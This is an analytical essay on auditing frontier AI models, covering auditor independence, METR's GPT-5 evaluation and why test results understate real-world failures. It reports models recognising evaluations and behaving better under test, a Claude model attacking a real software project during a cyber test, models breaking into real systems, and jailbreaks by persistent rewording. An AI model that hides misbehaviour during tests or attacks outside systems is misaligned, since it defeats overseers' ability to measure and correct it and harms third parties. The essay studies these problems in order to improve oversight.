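In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after an accounting fraud, and Andersen soon went out of business. AI developers would also choose and pay their auditors. Because there are so few developers, an auditor that lost one client could lose a large part of its income.

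Brundage and colleagues accept that this is a danger. They would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, standardise contracts so that companies cannot shop for a lenient firm, and impose a waiting period before people move between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The first three measures would help, but the developer being audited would still control the fee. A common fund that every developer paid into, and that assigned the auditors, would address the problem more directly.

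After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors and punish bad work. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. This non-profit body would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The proposal is also part of their answer to the objection that there are no settled standards to audit against.

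It is only a partial answer, because an inspector of accountants can compare their work with detailed accounting rules that took decades to develop, and no such rules exist for how much a model may help a would-be attacker or how often it may ignore an instruction. Until such rules exist, auditors will often have to compare a company with its own policy, and a company with an undemanding policy will find it easy to pass. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and also apply regulations and good industry practice. That would make audits more demanding, but two competent firms could then reach different conclusions about the same model, as two notified bodies might about the press camera.

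The shortage of experts may cause problems sooner. The December timetable gives six companies four weeks to hire auditors who understand machine learning, computer security, biological and chemical threats, and corporate governance. Brundage and colleagues suggest that firms form consortia or subcontract the work they cannot do, and that the field set up an accreditation programme. But many of the people who know how frontier models work have recently worked for a developer. A long waiting period would exclude some of the best candidates, while a short one would let people audit their former colleagues. The proposal addresses the need for both expertise and independence, but cannot fully meet it until more people have trained for the work.

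Some of its many co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would probably gain from a market for audits. Their case for more auditing therefore needs scrutiny, but there is less reason to doubt their concessions, including that the two highest levels are out of reach.

### METR's examination of GPT-5

METR is a Californian non-profit that measures what AI models can do without human help. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR examined whether the model could cause a catastrophe by greatly speeding up AI research, by surviving and spreading outside its developer's control, or by sabotaging tests and further development. METR described the work in *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025).

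METR had access to the model for about four weeks before release. METR could read its reasoning traces, the working notes a model writes before it answers, which OpenAI normally hides from users. OpenAI also confirmed a list of statements about the model's training and abilities. METR needed these confirmations because testers can underestimate a model if their tests miss an ability that its developer knows about.

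METR mainly measured GPT-5's time horizon, by giving it software tasks and recording how long skilled people took to do the same tasks. GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that took people 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly one hour to four and a half hours. METR judged that a model would need to handle far longer tasks to cause a catastrophe in any of the three ways, and concluded that GPT-5 was very unlikely to do so.

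This argument is reasonable, and the large margin allows for considerable measurement error. But it depends on GPT-5's limited capabilities, so it doesn't extend to later models that can handle much longer tasks. For those models, a developer has to argue either that the model would not misbehave or that the developer's controls would stop it, and both are harder to show. METR also did not assess other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and it had to trust OpenAI's answers about the training.

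METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR disclosed this in the report and noted that it was not its usual practice. METR does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, so the usual concern about fees did not apply, but OpenAI still controlled what METR could see and publish. An auditor's contract under the accord should therefore set out the right to publish as carefully as the fee.

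In 2025 METR, an outside reviewer, also examined Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the people using it. METR agreed that the risk was very low but questioned some of the report's reasoning and evidence, and readers would have missed those doubts if they had seen only the conclusion.

### Why the test results carry over less easily

Tests support a limit on the failure rate only if they resemble real use. The company that makes the press camera can list the gloves and lighting its tests have to cover, but nobody can make such a list for a general-purpose model. People find new uses for it every day, and other companies connect it to tools and data its developer has never seen. Rare failures also add up, since a service that answers a billion requests a day and goes badly wrong once in a million will do so 1,000 times a day. By the rule of three, testers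 would need about three million tests without a serious failure to support even a limit of one in a million.

Deliberate misuse also undermines the calculation, because an attacker can keep rewording a harmful request until the model complies. No worker tries hundreds of gloves to find one that the camera will miss. Suppose a model refuses 999 out of 1,000 versions of a request. A person who asks once has a 0.1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, a person who tries 1,000 versions has a 63% chance, and one who tries 3,000 has a 95% chance. A low average failure rate therefore gives little protection against someone persistent. Evaluators have to estimate how much time and skill it takes to find a failure, and that estimate can become outdated when someone publishes a better technique.

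Developers also replace or adjust their models often. If an audit takes three months and a company releases a new version every six weeks, the company will have released two newer versions by the time the report appears. Brundage and colleagues note that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one stops being true. Deep reviews would cover things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, while automatic monitoring would track the model itself. A new release or a serious incident would prompt a further review. This is more demanding than the FDA's change control plans, under which the maker mostly checks its own updates.

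Unlike a press camera, a frontier model may also recognise that it is being tested. GPT-5 sometimes wrote in its reasoning traces that it was probably being evaluated, and METR warned that this could affect the results. Suppose a model behaves badly in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60% of the tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 2%. If the next version recognises 90%, the measured rate will fall to 0.5%, although the model behaves no better in real use. If it recognises 99%, it has a 61% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure. An assessor who then applied the rule of three would conclude that the failure rate was below 0.3%, although it was 5% in real use.

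*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in October 2026, describes a cybersecurity test that July in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The institute had given the model internet access and switched off its usual cyber safeguards. It found that no harm resulted. Its researchers then replayed the scenario with several models. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The attack rate alone cannot show whether they had become better behaved, better at noticing tests, or both.

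The replays also showed that a model's answers about an action are weak evidence of what it will do. When researchers asked Mythos 5 separately, its answers often described such an attack as harmful. Yet telling it that the target belonged to a real person with no part in the test did not reduce how often it attacked.

Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. By September 2026 Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and Anthropic found that the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real. Unlike testing a press with a dummy hand, these tests put outsiders at risk. Auditors therefore have to check the test environment before they test such a model.

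More realistic tests make a model less likely to recognise that it is being tested, but they take longer to build, and a more capable model may still recognise them. Researchers can also study the model's internal signals. In 2025 Anthropic weakened the signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to use to recognise tests, and bad behaviour became somewhat more common in some of the tests. Such experiments help show how much recognising a test improves a model's results, but outsiders can run them only if the developer gives them access to the model's internals.

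Records of real use avoid the problem of artificial tests because nobody staged them. An auditor could draw a random sample of past sessions and count the failures, as researchers did for Waymo's cars using insurers' claims. However, the developer holds those records, and many contain private conversations or customers' confidential work. The auditor would need a contract that lets it choose the sample itself, or the developer could leave out the sessions that matter most.
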